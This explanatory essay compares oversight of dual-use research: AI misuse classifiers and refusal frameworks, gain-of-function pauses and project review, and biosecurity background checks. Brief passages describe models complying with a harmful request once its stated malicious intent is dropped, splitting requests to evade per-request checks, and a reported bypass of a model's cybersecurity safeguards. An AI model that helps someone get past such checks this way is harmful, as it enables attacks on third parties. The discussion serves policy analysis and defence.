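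On a close reading, the policy would have excused most of that work, because Category 1 also required a listed agent. But the complaint shows how much routine biology a rule based on outcomes alone would cover, and how easily a trained reader could misunderstand the combined rule. The policy was not yet in force, so the workshop recorded only the burden people expected.

Participants did not agree on a better rule. Some wanted a list of agents for guidance, but one feared that anything off the list would then seem "automatically okay". One suggested replacing words such as "likely" with stated levels of confidence, as intelligence analysts do. Others wanted more than the illustrative examples in the government's companion guidance. They asked which real experiments had prompted the policy, so that they could use them to explain it to scientists.

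### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic's first rule for Claude Fable 5 was much cruder than any of these. When the company released the model in June 2026, its safeguards sent flagged requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The safeguards flagged almost all biology requests. A year earlier, the company had wanted to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

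Anthropic expected the broad rule to frustrate people with harmless questions, but accepted this because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards left over 95% of sessions unaffected. But most sessions presumably have nothing to do with biology, so biologists could still have been affected often. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* later reported that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

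The classifier learns what to block from a set of written rules, which Anthropic calls its constitution. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules and checked that the new version still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research.

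The update, released on 7 August 2026, cut biology-related fallbacks by 85%. It eased restrictions on everyday health and classroom questions and let healthcare professionals get more help with clinical tasks.

The 85% figure measures how often the classifier fires. It doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, and the announcement includes no matching figure for harmful requests that get through. Anthropic later described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If that is right, a working biologist might have noticed little change.

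Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic notes that producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. It also notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom, so a similar project today would involve toxicology from the start. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented early-stage drug-development work by its Mythos and Opus models but acknowledged that its most capable model still blocked such tasks. The fallback for flagged biology queries was still in place in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

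The restriction applies to a topic only when the model is powerful. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions directly because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. Select agent rules have no equivalent, since a laboratory can't expect the same experiment to work with a weaker version of anthrax.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are clearly harmful or dual-use. It also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dual-use work, a category it calls the safety margin.

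A simple comparison of costs shows why a developer might do this. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the extra damage if the strong model answers a harmful request, and $C$ the loss if a harmless request goes to the weaker model. Blocking has the lower expected cost when $pH > (1-p)C$, or equivalently when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If $H$ is a million times $C$, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. That includes a request with a one-in-10,000 chance, even though it is 99.99% likely to be innocent.

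Without improving the classifier, a developer who moves the boundary to block fewer harmless requests will also let more harmful ones through, and vice versa. Suppose the safety margin contains 10,000 harmless requests and one well-disguised harmful request. If the developer removes the margin, all 10,001 get through. If the developer widens it, the classifier may stop another disguised request, but it will also block thousands more harmless ones.

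A better classifier can flag fewer ordinary questions by mistake while also catching more disguised harmful ones. Anthropic said its August update made the classifier better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones, but the update also seems to have moved the boundary so that more requests were permitted. Without error rates for harmful requests, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came at the expense of safety.

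The fallback to Opus also justifies a wider margin, because a blocked user still gets an answer, which makes $C$ smaller than it would be after an outright refusal. $H$ is harder to estimate. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model probably fell short of the next risk level, but found that Anthropic had relied largely on subjective evidence. So even an automated rule depends on an expert judgement much like the one in Category 2.

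### Judging the content of an answer

Restricting a whole topic treats very different questions alike. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose weighing what an answer would contribute to an attack against how it would help defenders. They also want developers to disregard users' stated purposes, since attackers can easily hide their real ones. Most of the team works for Irregular, an AI security company.

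One example of the problem is a request to copy files, probably containing passwords, from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused when the request began with an openly malicious introduction and complied when it did not. The refusals were reasonable, but it is worrying that an attacker could get help by leaving out the purpose.

The framework rates each request on five properties:

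| Property | What experts estimate | Lowest to highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to expert with over ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to protection against wide classes of attack |
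| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such requests | Almost never to routinely |

To develop these properties, security experts wrote sample requests and labelled them, ignoring any stated intent. They then looked for pairs that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different treatment, and revised the properties until they found no more obvious cases.

In one pair of requests, one user asks how to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer, and another asks how to do the same on network equipment. Three standard schemes for classifying attacks put both requests in the same category. Linder and colleagues rated the Windows request as less risky, less complex and more common among legitimate users, so a developer could answer it and refuse the other.

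In their examples of offensive contribution, finding vulnerabilities in a private program contributes little to an attack, writing code to exploit them contributes much more, and going on to find and attack targets completes most of the work. Anthropic's boundary for Fable 5.1 falls between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, so its cybersecurity rule is closer to this approach than its biology rule is.

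Developers using the framework must still decide how cautious to be. Linder and colleagues describe three possible policies, and the strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would block a request to review a company's internet address settings and recommend security improvements, because the experts rated the risk as medium. The other two policies would allow it. A developer can therefore still block too much, but can see which rating caused the refusal.

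The proposal also has practical weaknesses. Linder and colleagues had experts label requests by hand and did not build a system to automate the labeling. The experts sometimes disagreed, particularly about how often legitimate users would make a given request. The framework also considers each request separately, so it is vulnerable to the request-splitting that worried Wybitul. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an attack campaign that Anthropic reported, as evidence that this happens in practice.

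### Adding verified context

Some of the five properties already depend on who is asking. Scanning a program for weaknesses has a large defensive benefit if the user maintains the program, and none if the user stole it. Expected frequency is an estimate of how often ordinary users make a request, and Linder and colleagues treat a rare request as a weak sign of bad intent. They refuse to judge an individual's stated purpose, but they still make a rough guess about purpose based on how users behave on average.

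Verified context could replace that average with better evidence about the account. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind is harmful when it comes from the public, but only one in ten million when it comes from a vetted laboratory. With a threshold of one in a million, the developer would refuse the public but help the laboratory because of its credentials, even though the wording and potential damage were the same. These rates are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones.

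Linder and colleagues suggest something similar as an extension, with access levels ranging from basic registration to a full identity check. They also suggest measuring how much an answer adds to what the user could already do, which would require information about the user. An expert-level answer adds less to a specialist's abilities than to a novice's, though a malicious specialist could make better use of it. Verification might also help with requests that are split into pieces, because someone who cannot easily open new accounts has to ask for all the pieces under one name, and the developer can then review them together.

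Anthropic has exempted some users from its biology classifiers, which is a simple use of verified context. It vetted them by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information. Anthropic lifted the restriction based on this judgement of the organisation, without assessing each request.

A content-based rule could limit such exemptions. If an answer would provide most of what a catastrophic attack requires and legitimate users almost never need it, even a small chance that a vetted person would misuse it may be too high. The anthrax case, in which the suspect worked in the biodefence programme, is a reason not to treat that chance as zero.

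## Gain-of-function pauses and project review

When a rule has identified a worrying kind of research, governments have sometimes stopped all the projects it covers and sometimes reviewed them one at a time. A pause is quick and requires little knowledge of individual projects, but it also stops harmless work. Review can let harmless work continue, but it can catch dangerous proposals only if they reach the reviewers.

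Gain-of-function research in the United States has gone through three pauses, with a period of case-by-case review between the last two.

| Pause | Who began it | What it covered | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | 39 influenza researchers | Experiments that could help H5N1 bird flu spread among mammals | The researchers ended it after some governments had set conditions for the work |
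| October 2014 to December 2017 | The White House | Federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread | The health department adopted a review framework, P3CO |
| From May 2025 | President Trump, by executive order | Federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any pathogen | Agencies must first issue guidance and set up a review body |

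### The voluntary pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which set off a dispute over whether journals should publish the work in full. Thirty-nine influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced in January 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments decide how to oversee it.

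The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared that work should resume in countries that had decided on conditions for it. Scientists with US funding had to wait until the following month, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published rules for reviewing H5N1 proposals before funding them.

A voluntary pause was feasible because few laboratories did this work, and their leaders probably knew one another. It carried no penalties and did not bind anyone who hadn't signed.

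### The funding pause of 2014

Laboratory accidents revived the subject two years later. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two of them. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration came across vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but both weakened the argument that good laboratories could be relied on to contain a more dangerous virus.

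In October 2014 the White House paused funding for research that agencies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. NIH identified 21 projects that contained such experiments and later exempted 10 of them. Agencies could grant exemptions for work that public health or national security urgently required, and several went to scientists trying to develop mice that could catch MERS, so that they could test treatments.

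During the pause, NIH commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered more than a thousand pages. Gryphon mostly compared the risks of modified viruses with those of ordinary ones, because data on laboratory accidents were too scarce to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic. The comparison helped officials see which experiments were riskier than others, but it could not show whether any was safe enough to fund.

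The NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, drew on the assessment and concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The board recommended that experts from several fields review such work before it was funded, and that the government find ways to cover privately funded research too. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own framework that December, ending the pause. The framework applied only to research that HHS funded.

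### How P3CO worked

The framework, usually known as P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight), made the funding agency responsible for identifying proposals that needed special review. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this work, a programme officer looked for possible cases among the proposals the institute was considering funding. A committee then decided which ones to refer to the department.

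The agency had to refer any proposal that it "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A potential pandemic pathogen was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It was enhanced if someone had made it more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were, and the framework also excluded surveillance and vaccine production.

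HHS officials from several fields, coordinated by the department's preparedness office, ASPR, reviewed what the agency sent them. A proposal had to meet eight criteria:

- independent experts had judged the science sound;
- the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the potential benefits to society justified the risks;
- no safer method could answer the question equally well;
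- the scientist and institution could do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents;
- they would communicate the results responsibly;
- the type of funding allowed continuing oversight;
- the research was ethically justifiable.

Only the fifth criterion was mainly about who was asking. HHS officials told GAO that they judged it partly on the institution's record of following safety rules. No criterion directly addressed whether a scientist might misuse the results, so P3CO was better suited to preventing accidents than to catching someone with bad intentions.

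The group could recommend funding a project, changing it or turning it down, but the funding agency made the final decision. If the agency funded the project, it wrote any extra conditions into the grant and oversaw the work itself. HHS published short descriptions of the projects but did not name the reviewers or explain how they applied the criteria.

### Four referrals

By September 2022, nearly five years after P3CO began, HHS had reviewed three proposals, all from NIAID and on influenza. NIH had first funded two of them in 2013 and stopped them in 2014, and HHS cleared them in 2018. HHS found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

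GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) puts the total at four projects by July 2025. Researchers made three acceptable by changing them or removing parts, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the reviewers agreed that no safer method could have answered the same question, but they still recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits.

Four is a small number next to the 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving agents on the DURC list that NIH supported each year over roughly the same period. The gap shows that NIH's own screening settled almost every case before the department saw it. It is not evidence that risky work was slipping through, because most of these proposals and projects would not have met P3CO's much narrower definition.

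The framework may also have changed research that isn't included in the count of reviews. When NIAID's committee found that a proposal qualified, the researcher could go through departmental review, remove or modify the work that triggered it, or submit a different proposal. Dropping a risky experiment at that point would have reduced the danger slightly without adding to the number of reviews, but merely describing the experiment differently could also have kept the number down.

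### The audits of 2023

GAO's main criticism in 2023 was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that it could mean a dangerous result was more likely than not, while others might read it as requiring certainty. An experiment with a 30% chance of producing an enhanced pandemic pathogen would not have been sent to the department under either reading.

Officials at HHS and the CDC accepted that the wording of the criteria was subjective and that more clarity would help. NIH officials considered the criteria well defined, yet NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. If a funding agency failed to refer a proposal that needed review, HHS reviewers could not correct the mistake, because they saw only the proposals the agency sent.

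GAO's auditors also could not tell whether the reviewers had the right expertise, because HHS kept their identities confidential. The review group's chair cited the members' privacy and safety, and officials described threats against staff whom people linked to gain-of-function research. GAO thought HHS could at least publish the reviewers' qualifications without their names. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations on definitions and transparency, and by December 2025 it had not carried out either one.

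Another gap was that HHS had not made SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, a select agent. HHS decided against this because hospitals and testing centres would then have faced inspections and extra reporting during the pandemic, and the law let HHS waive these requirements for at most 60 days. Laboratories could therefore study the virus without the controls that apply to many rarer pathogens.

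In a January 2023 draft report, the NSABB warned that limiting the definition to pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent could lead officials to overlook dangerous research. According to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, the board proposed widening it to include pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible. The proposal reversed part of the board's 2016 advice, on which HHS had based P3CO.

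### The dispute over EcoHealth Alliance

The most bitter argument about which research escaped review concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. From 2014 it held an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses, and it passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some experiments there combined parts of different bat viruses to learn whether such viruses might infect people.

In 2016, NIH staff warned EcoHealth that its work combining viruses might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and offered to stop and notify NIH if any of the combined viruses grew much better than the original. NIH accepted the argument and wrote a very similar condition into the grant. It later decided that the work did not need P3CO review either.

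In one experiment, mice infected with a combined virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had broken a condition of its grant by not reporting this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018 and had not broken the condition.

Critics such as the Republican senator Rand Paul and the molecular biologist Richard Ebright argue that this was gain-of-function research and that NIH should have stopped it or sent it to HHS. NIH answered that the bat viruses had never been shown to infect people, so nobody could reasonably have expected a pandemic pathogen. It also pointed out that these viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have been its source.

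The two sides were partly using different definitions. The combined virus did have an enhanced property, which is gain-of-function in the broad sense. P3CO applied more narrowly, to pathogens that already looked capable of causing a pandemic and to results that experts expected in advance. Under that definition, NIH had a reasonable case. Its position was weaker in that it made the decision itself, about research it was already funding, and then relied on EcoHealth to report any problems.

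The HHS inspector general published an audit of these grants in the same month as GAO's. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) summarised the inspector general's audit as a call for NIH to improve its oversight. The inspector general found that NIH had recognised possible risks but had not monitored the grants effectively, and had given EcoHealth little guidance on complying with the special condition. One progress report arrived almost two years late. In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

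### The order of May 2025

By then the government already had a replacement for P3CO, a 2024 policy that combined oversight of DURC and pandemic pathogens and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Its future became uncertain in January, when the new administration told agencies to review rules that were not yet in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that P3CO and the other older rules still applied in the meantime.

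On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The officials took more than 14 months, which left universities that had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy waiting for new rules.

NIH carried out the suspension in June 2025. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics. These projects may have been included because the order's definition lists resistance to treatment as one of its seven outcomes, and scientists who develop tuberculosis drugs often have to study how the bacteria become resistant. NIH also halted some antibody research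 that had no direct connection to a pathogen.

The 2014 pause applied to three kinds of virus and affected 21 projects. The 2025 pause was defined by research outcomes, with no list of viruses, and affected 40. Defining a pause by outcomes makes it harder to evade by working on an unlisted organism, but it also covers more ordinary medical research.

### American policy in December 2026

The policy that replaced the 2024 text came out in July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya announced it as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. No federal agency may fund a project that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. A new body reviews, case by case, projects that "could potentially" do so.

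| | P3CO, 2017 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who flags a proposal | The funding agency | The scientist, in a declaration that the institution certifies and the funding agency checks |
| Who reviews it | A group of HHS officials | A single body for the whole government, with members from science, security and law enforcement |
| What reviewers ask | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Whether the project stays clear of the banned category |
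| Who decides | The funding agency, which may reject the group's advice | The funding agency, after the body's recommendation |
| What the government publishes | Descriptions of the projects | A yearly report on the body's recommendations |

Under P3CO, a scientist could propose to make a pandemic virus more transmissible and try to show that the benefits justified the risk. HHS approved two such projects in 2018. Under the 2026 policy, the scientist must submit a plan showing how the experiments will avoid a banned result. Reviewers can still weigh benefits, especially for vaccines and treatments, but only when deciding whether the project belongs in the banned category.

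This makes the boundary between "substantial risk" and "could potentially" very important, and the US government defined neither phrase clearly. It did define a similar phrase, "has the potential", with much the same wording about non-trivial likelihood as in 2024, which partly addresses GAO's complaint about the older framework. But the definitions don't specify how much more likely an outcome must be before a reviewable project becomes a forbidden one.

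Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of this research, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict, 虎嗅网 reported. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, saw it as an attempt to scare scientists away from all infectious disease research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also describes supporters of tighter regulation who fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules.

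The policy closes some older gaps. Institutions that receive any federal life-science money must report relevant privately funded projects once a year. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. EcoHealth had a similar duty, but only as a special condition of one grant.

The new system is only partly in place. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to give research institutions guidance, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, or until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the 2025 suspension will end only when both the guidance and the review body exist. It is unclear whether agencies have met either condition. Until NIH sets its own requirements, the projects it stopped in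 2025 remain on hold, including any that the new reviewers might readily approve.

### Did the pauses help?

Supporters of pauses can point out that scientists can restart a delayed experiment but can't recall an escaped virus. Two of the three pauses also led fairly directly to new rules. HHS wrote its H5N1 funding rules during and just after the 2012 moratorium, and the 2014 pause gave the government time to commission an assessment, consult the NSABB and create P3CO. Scientists who wanted their funding back had a strong reason to take part, and might not have done so if the work had continued.

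Three years was a long time to pause research for P3CO, a framework that left its central phrase undefined. The government wrote the much more detailed 2024 policy mostly in response to criticisms of P3CO, and did so without stopping any research. The 2025 pause began by setting aside rules that were due to take effect the next day. A pause can give officials time to write better rules, but they still have to use that time, and the people the pause harms usually can't make them hurry.

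The size of that loss depends on what the research would have achieved, and experts disagree about this. Of eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, seven thought that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens. The experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One expert who thought it had helped cited its use in quickly testing a COVID-19 vaccine. Another, who disagreed, argued that developers respond to threats found in nature, not to viruses made in a laboratory.

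The risk is equally hard to estimate. Seven of the eight experts named no outbreak or illness that had definitely come from this research. The eighth believed that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". The origin of the pandemic is still disputed, and people's views on it will strongly affect whether they think the risk justified losing three years of influenza research.

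The objection that risky work fell outside the pauses is easier to support. The 2014 pause stopped attempts to develop a mouse model of MERS until NIH granted exemptions, while the bat coronavirus work in Wuhan continued. The 2014 and 2025 pauses applied only to federal funding, so they did not stop research funded privately or by other governments. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research. Such investment would reduce laboratory accidents but do little to prevent misuse of published results.

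On this evidence, the most defensible pause is narrow and quickly exempts work with clear benefits and modest risks. The 2014 pause came closest, since it covered three kinds of virus and NIH released nearly half of the projects from it, but it was still far too slow for the rest.

### Pauses in AI

AI has also had a government-ordered pause. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that Anthropic responded by blocking everyone.

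The order made access depend on the user's nationality, so an American could lawfully use a model that a foreign colleague could not. But nobody had verified users' nationality in advance, and Anthropic presumably had no reliable record of it for most of them. The only sure way to comply was to treat every user as foreign, which meant pausing two models for everyone.

The government was worried about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written explanation. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

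The licence requirement lasted less than three weeks. The department dropped it on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In a letter quoted in Asokan's *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the company with working closely with the government to address the risks. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

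This was much faster than any of the biology pauses, probably because officials were negotiating with one company about a specific weakness. Officials in 2014 were trying to write a policy for a whole field. Users also lost less, since they could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8.

The drawback of a quick settlement with one company is that other developers could not easily tell from it how serious a flaw in their own safeguards would have to be before the government stepped in. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, around the same time, officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That request was narrower because it let vetted partners keep working, and OpenAI knew who they were.

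On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As in the 2012 moratorium, the people doing the work stopped voluntarily and will decide when to resume. But the influenza researchers included the leaders of competing laboratories, who all stopped together, while Anthropic's competitors can continue releasing models and some of its customers may move to them.

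Tying the pause to better filters is more sensible than choosing a number of days, as long as Anthropic explains what counts as better. Anthropic did not publish error rates for harmful requests with its August update to Fable 5's biology classifier, and a decision to end the pause would be more convincing if it included them.

A pause on general release would also mainly disadvantage people who have no way to prove who they are, because developers could still give a new model to vetted customers first.

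### Would AI users have to flag themselves?

If a developer approved individual projects, it would know little about them beyond what applicants wrote. OpenAI's biology programme already works roughly like this. AI authorisation would therefore depend on applicants' honesty as much as the American biology rules do.

The default is different, however. A scientist who declares a project harmless can usually go ahead unless an official disagrees. When a classifier has flagged an AI user's request, the user remains subject to the ordinary safeguards unless they come forward to gain access, so they have less to gain by keeping quiet. But if the classifier misses a dangerous request, the user gets an answer without applying, much as a proposal that NIH failed to refer never reached P3CO's reviewers.

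Applicants could still lie about their projects, and whether that pays depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Under the 2026 biology policy, a scientist who admits that a project might qualify faces a review of about three months. One who falsely denies it risks up to 60 months without federal life-science funding. If reviewers audited 25% of denials and always spotted the false ones, the expected loss from lying would be

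$$0.25 \times 60 = 15 \text{ months},$$

which is five times the delay from telling the truth. But 25% is a ceiling, and the policy sets no minimum. If reviewers audited only 5%, the expected loss would fall to three months, and a scientist who cared only about time would have no reason to be honest. If review might also end in rejection, lying would look better still. These sums leave out reputation and conscience, which probably keep most scientists honest anyway.

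An AI developer, by contrast, could use software to check every request against the approved project, so the chance of detection might be high, but the usual penalty is losing an account. A stronger deterrent would have to come from the user's employer or the law.

Continuous checking would be most useful for changes that nobody planned. NIH learned about EcoHealth's experiments mainly from progress reports, while an AI developer could notice within minutes that users on a vaccine project had started asking about something else. But research often changes direction for good reasons, and software that interrupted users over every unexpected question would soon become a nuisance. A user could also take the suspicious questions to another company's model.

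P3CO also left important decisions with agencies that wanted the research to happen. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full chamber in September, would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board to approve or reject federal funding for high-risk research. A developer that approves its own customers' projects has a similar conflict of interest, since every rejection turns away a paying customer. But the developer also has something to lose from approving the wrong project, as Anthropic found when its best models went offline because of the government's concern about a single weakness.

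## Background checks on individuals

Reviewers of a project judge the proposed work and learn little about the people who will do it. For work with select agents, the US government also checks the people. Anyone who could carry, use or otherwise get hold of one of these pathogens or toxins needs individual approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Workers whose duties don't give them access to the agent don't need approval, but an approved person should escort them.

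### The security risk assessment

The check, known as the security risk assessment, is a search of records. An applicant sends the FBI a form and a set of fingerprints. As the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) explains, analysts then search criminal, immigration, military and terrorism databases for any of these facts:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
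- an outstanding warrant that makes the person a fugitive;
- illegal drug use;
- unlawful presence in the United States;
- commitment to a mental institution, or a formal ruling of mental incapacity;
- citizenship of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident;
- work for the government of such a country;
- a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
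- membership of a terrorist organisation, or work for one;
- reasonable suspicion, by a federal agency, of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation or spying for a foreign power.

Someone with one of these facts on record is a "restricted person". The FBI sends its finding to the CDC or the Agriculture Department, which grants or denies access. The rules make little allowance for circumstances. A scientist who smoked marijuana in the past year can fail the check even in a state where marijuana is legal, because federal law still prohibits it.

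The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported that 8,902 people held approval at the end of 2024. Approval lasts three years, down from five in 2009. The FBI identified 18 restricted people in 2024. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. Four of the 18 appealed and lost.

Refusals have always been rare. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments since the programme began and had restricted 500 people, or about one in 177. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) attributed a similarly low rate to laboratories screening people very effectively before sending their names to the FBI. The National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, also from 2009, said it could equally mean that the criteria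 were too loose. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how many dangerous people have applied.

### What a records search misses

The FBI can find only what someone has entered in a database it can search. The only foreign police records on its list of sources are Canadian, so it may find little about a scientist who grew up in France or India. The list doesn't include interviews with colleagues or former employers.

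Most mental illness also does not affect the result. People with depression or bipolar disorder remain eligible, as do people who have entered hospital voluntarily. The National Academies asked the programme to explain this more clearly, because many researchers wrongly believed that they could lose their access if they received treatment.

The automatic rules can also be too harsh. In 2009 a disqualifying conviction barred a person for life, however old it was, and an appeal could correct only factual mistakes. Of the 192 people refused by then, 58 had appealed and 22 had won, which suggests about one refusal in nine rested on a mistake. Officials who grant security clearances consider how old an offence is and what has happened since. The National Academies recommended doing the same in appeals over select agents, but not in every case, because judging each case individually would be slower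 and more expensive.

Between renewals, the FBI receives an automatic alert if police arrest an approved person. For applicants born abroad, it also receives alerts from the Department of Homeland Security's fingerprint system. These alerts come sooner than the three-year renewal check, but someone planning a first offence may do nothing that triggers one.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

The government introduced this check in response to the anthrax letters of 2001. The man the FBI blames for those letters presumably passed the check, since he kept his access to anthrax until 2007.

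Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years at USAMRIID, the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the evidence against him. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he killed himself in July 2008, so no court tested that evidence.

The most important evidence came from genetic tests, which by 2007 had led the FBI to conclude that the anthrax in the letters descended from a single batch, RMR-1029, that Ivins had created and looked after. Investigators then examined everyone with access to the batch, including people at two other laboratories that had received samples, and ruled out all but Ivins.

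The rest of the evidence against Ivins was circumstantial. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him and which he could not explain well. His vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and recovered afterwards, which gave him a possible motive. Post offices near his home had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the attacks. The letters were posted from a mailbox outside the Princeton office of a sorority he had been obsessed with for decades. Investigators also believed he had given them a misleading sample from the flask.

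Investigators spent years on other suspects before they settled on Ivins. In 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory. Hatfill had previously had access to the anthrax strain used in the attacks, seemed to know how someone might send it by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against it. All of this had innocent explanations. Biodefence specialists often imagined such attacks for training exercises, and Hatfill was taking the antibiotic for a persistent infection. The FBI eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. A screener who relied on suspicious signs like these could easily have turned him away.

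### Doubts about the science

Much of the case depends on the link between the letters and the flask. In 2011 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the science and found the link less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed. The council noted that it was difficult to apply formal statistics to the FBI's collection of samples and to measure how strongly the results tied the letters to the flask.

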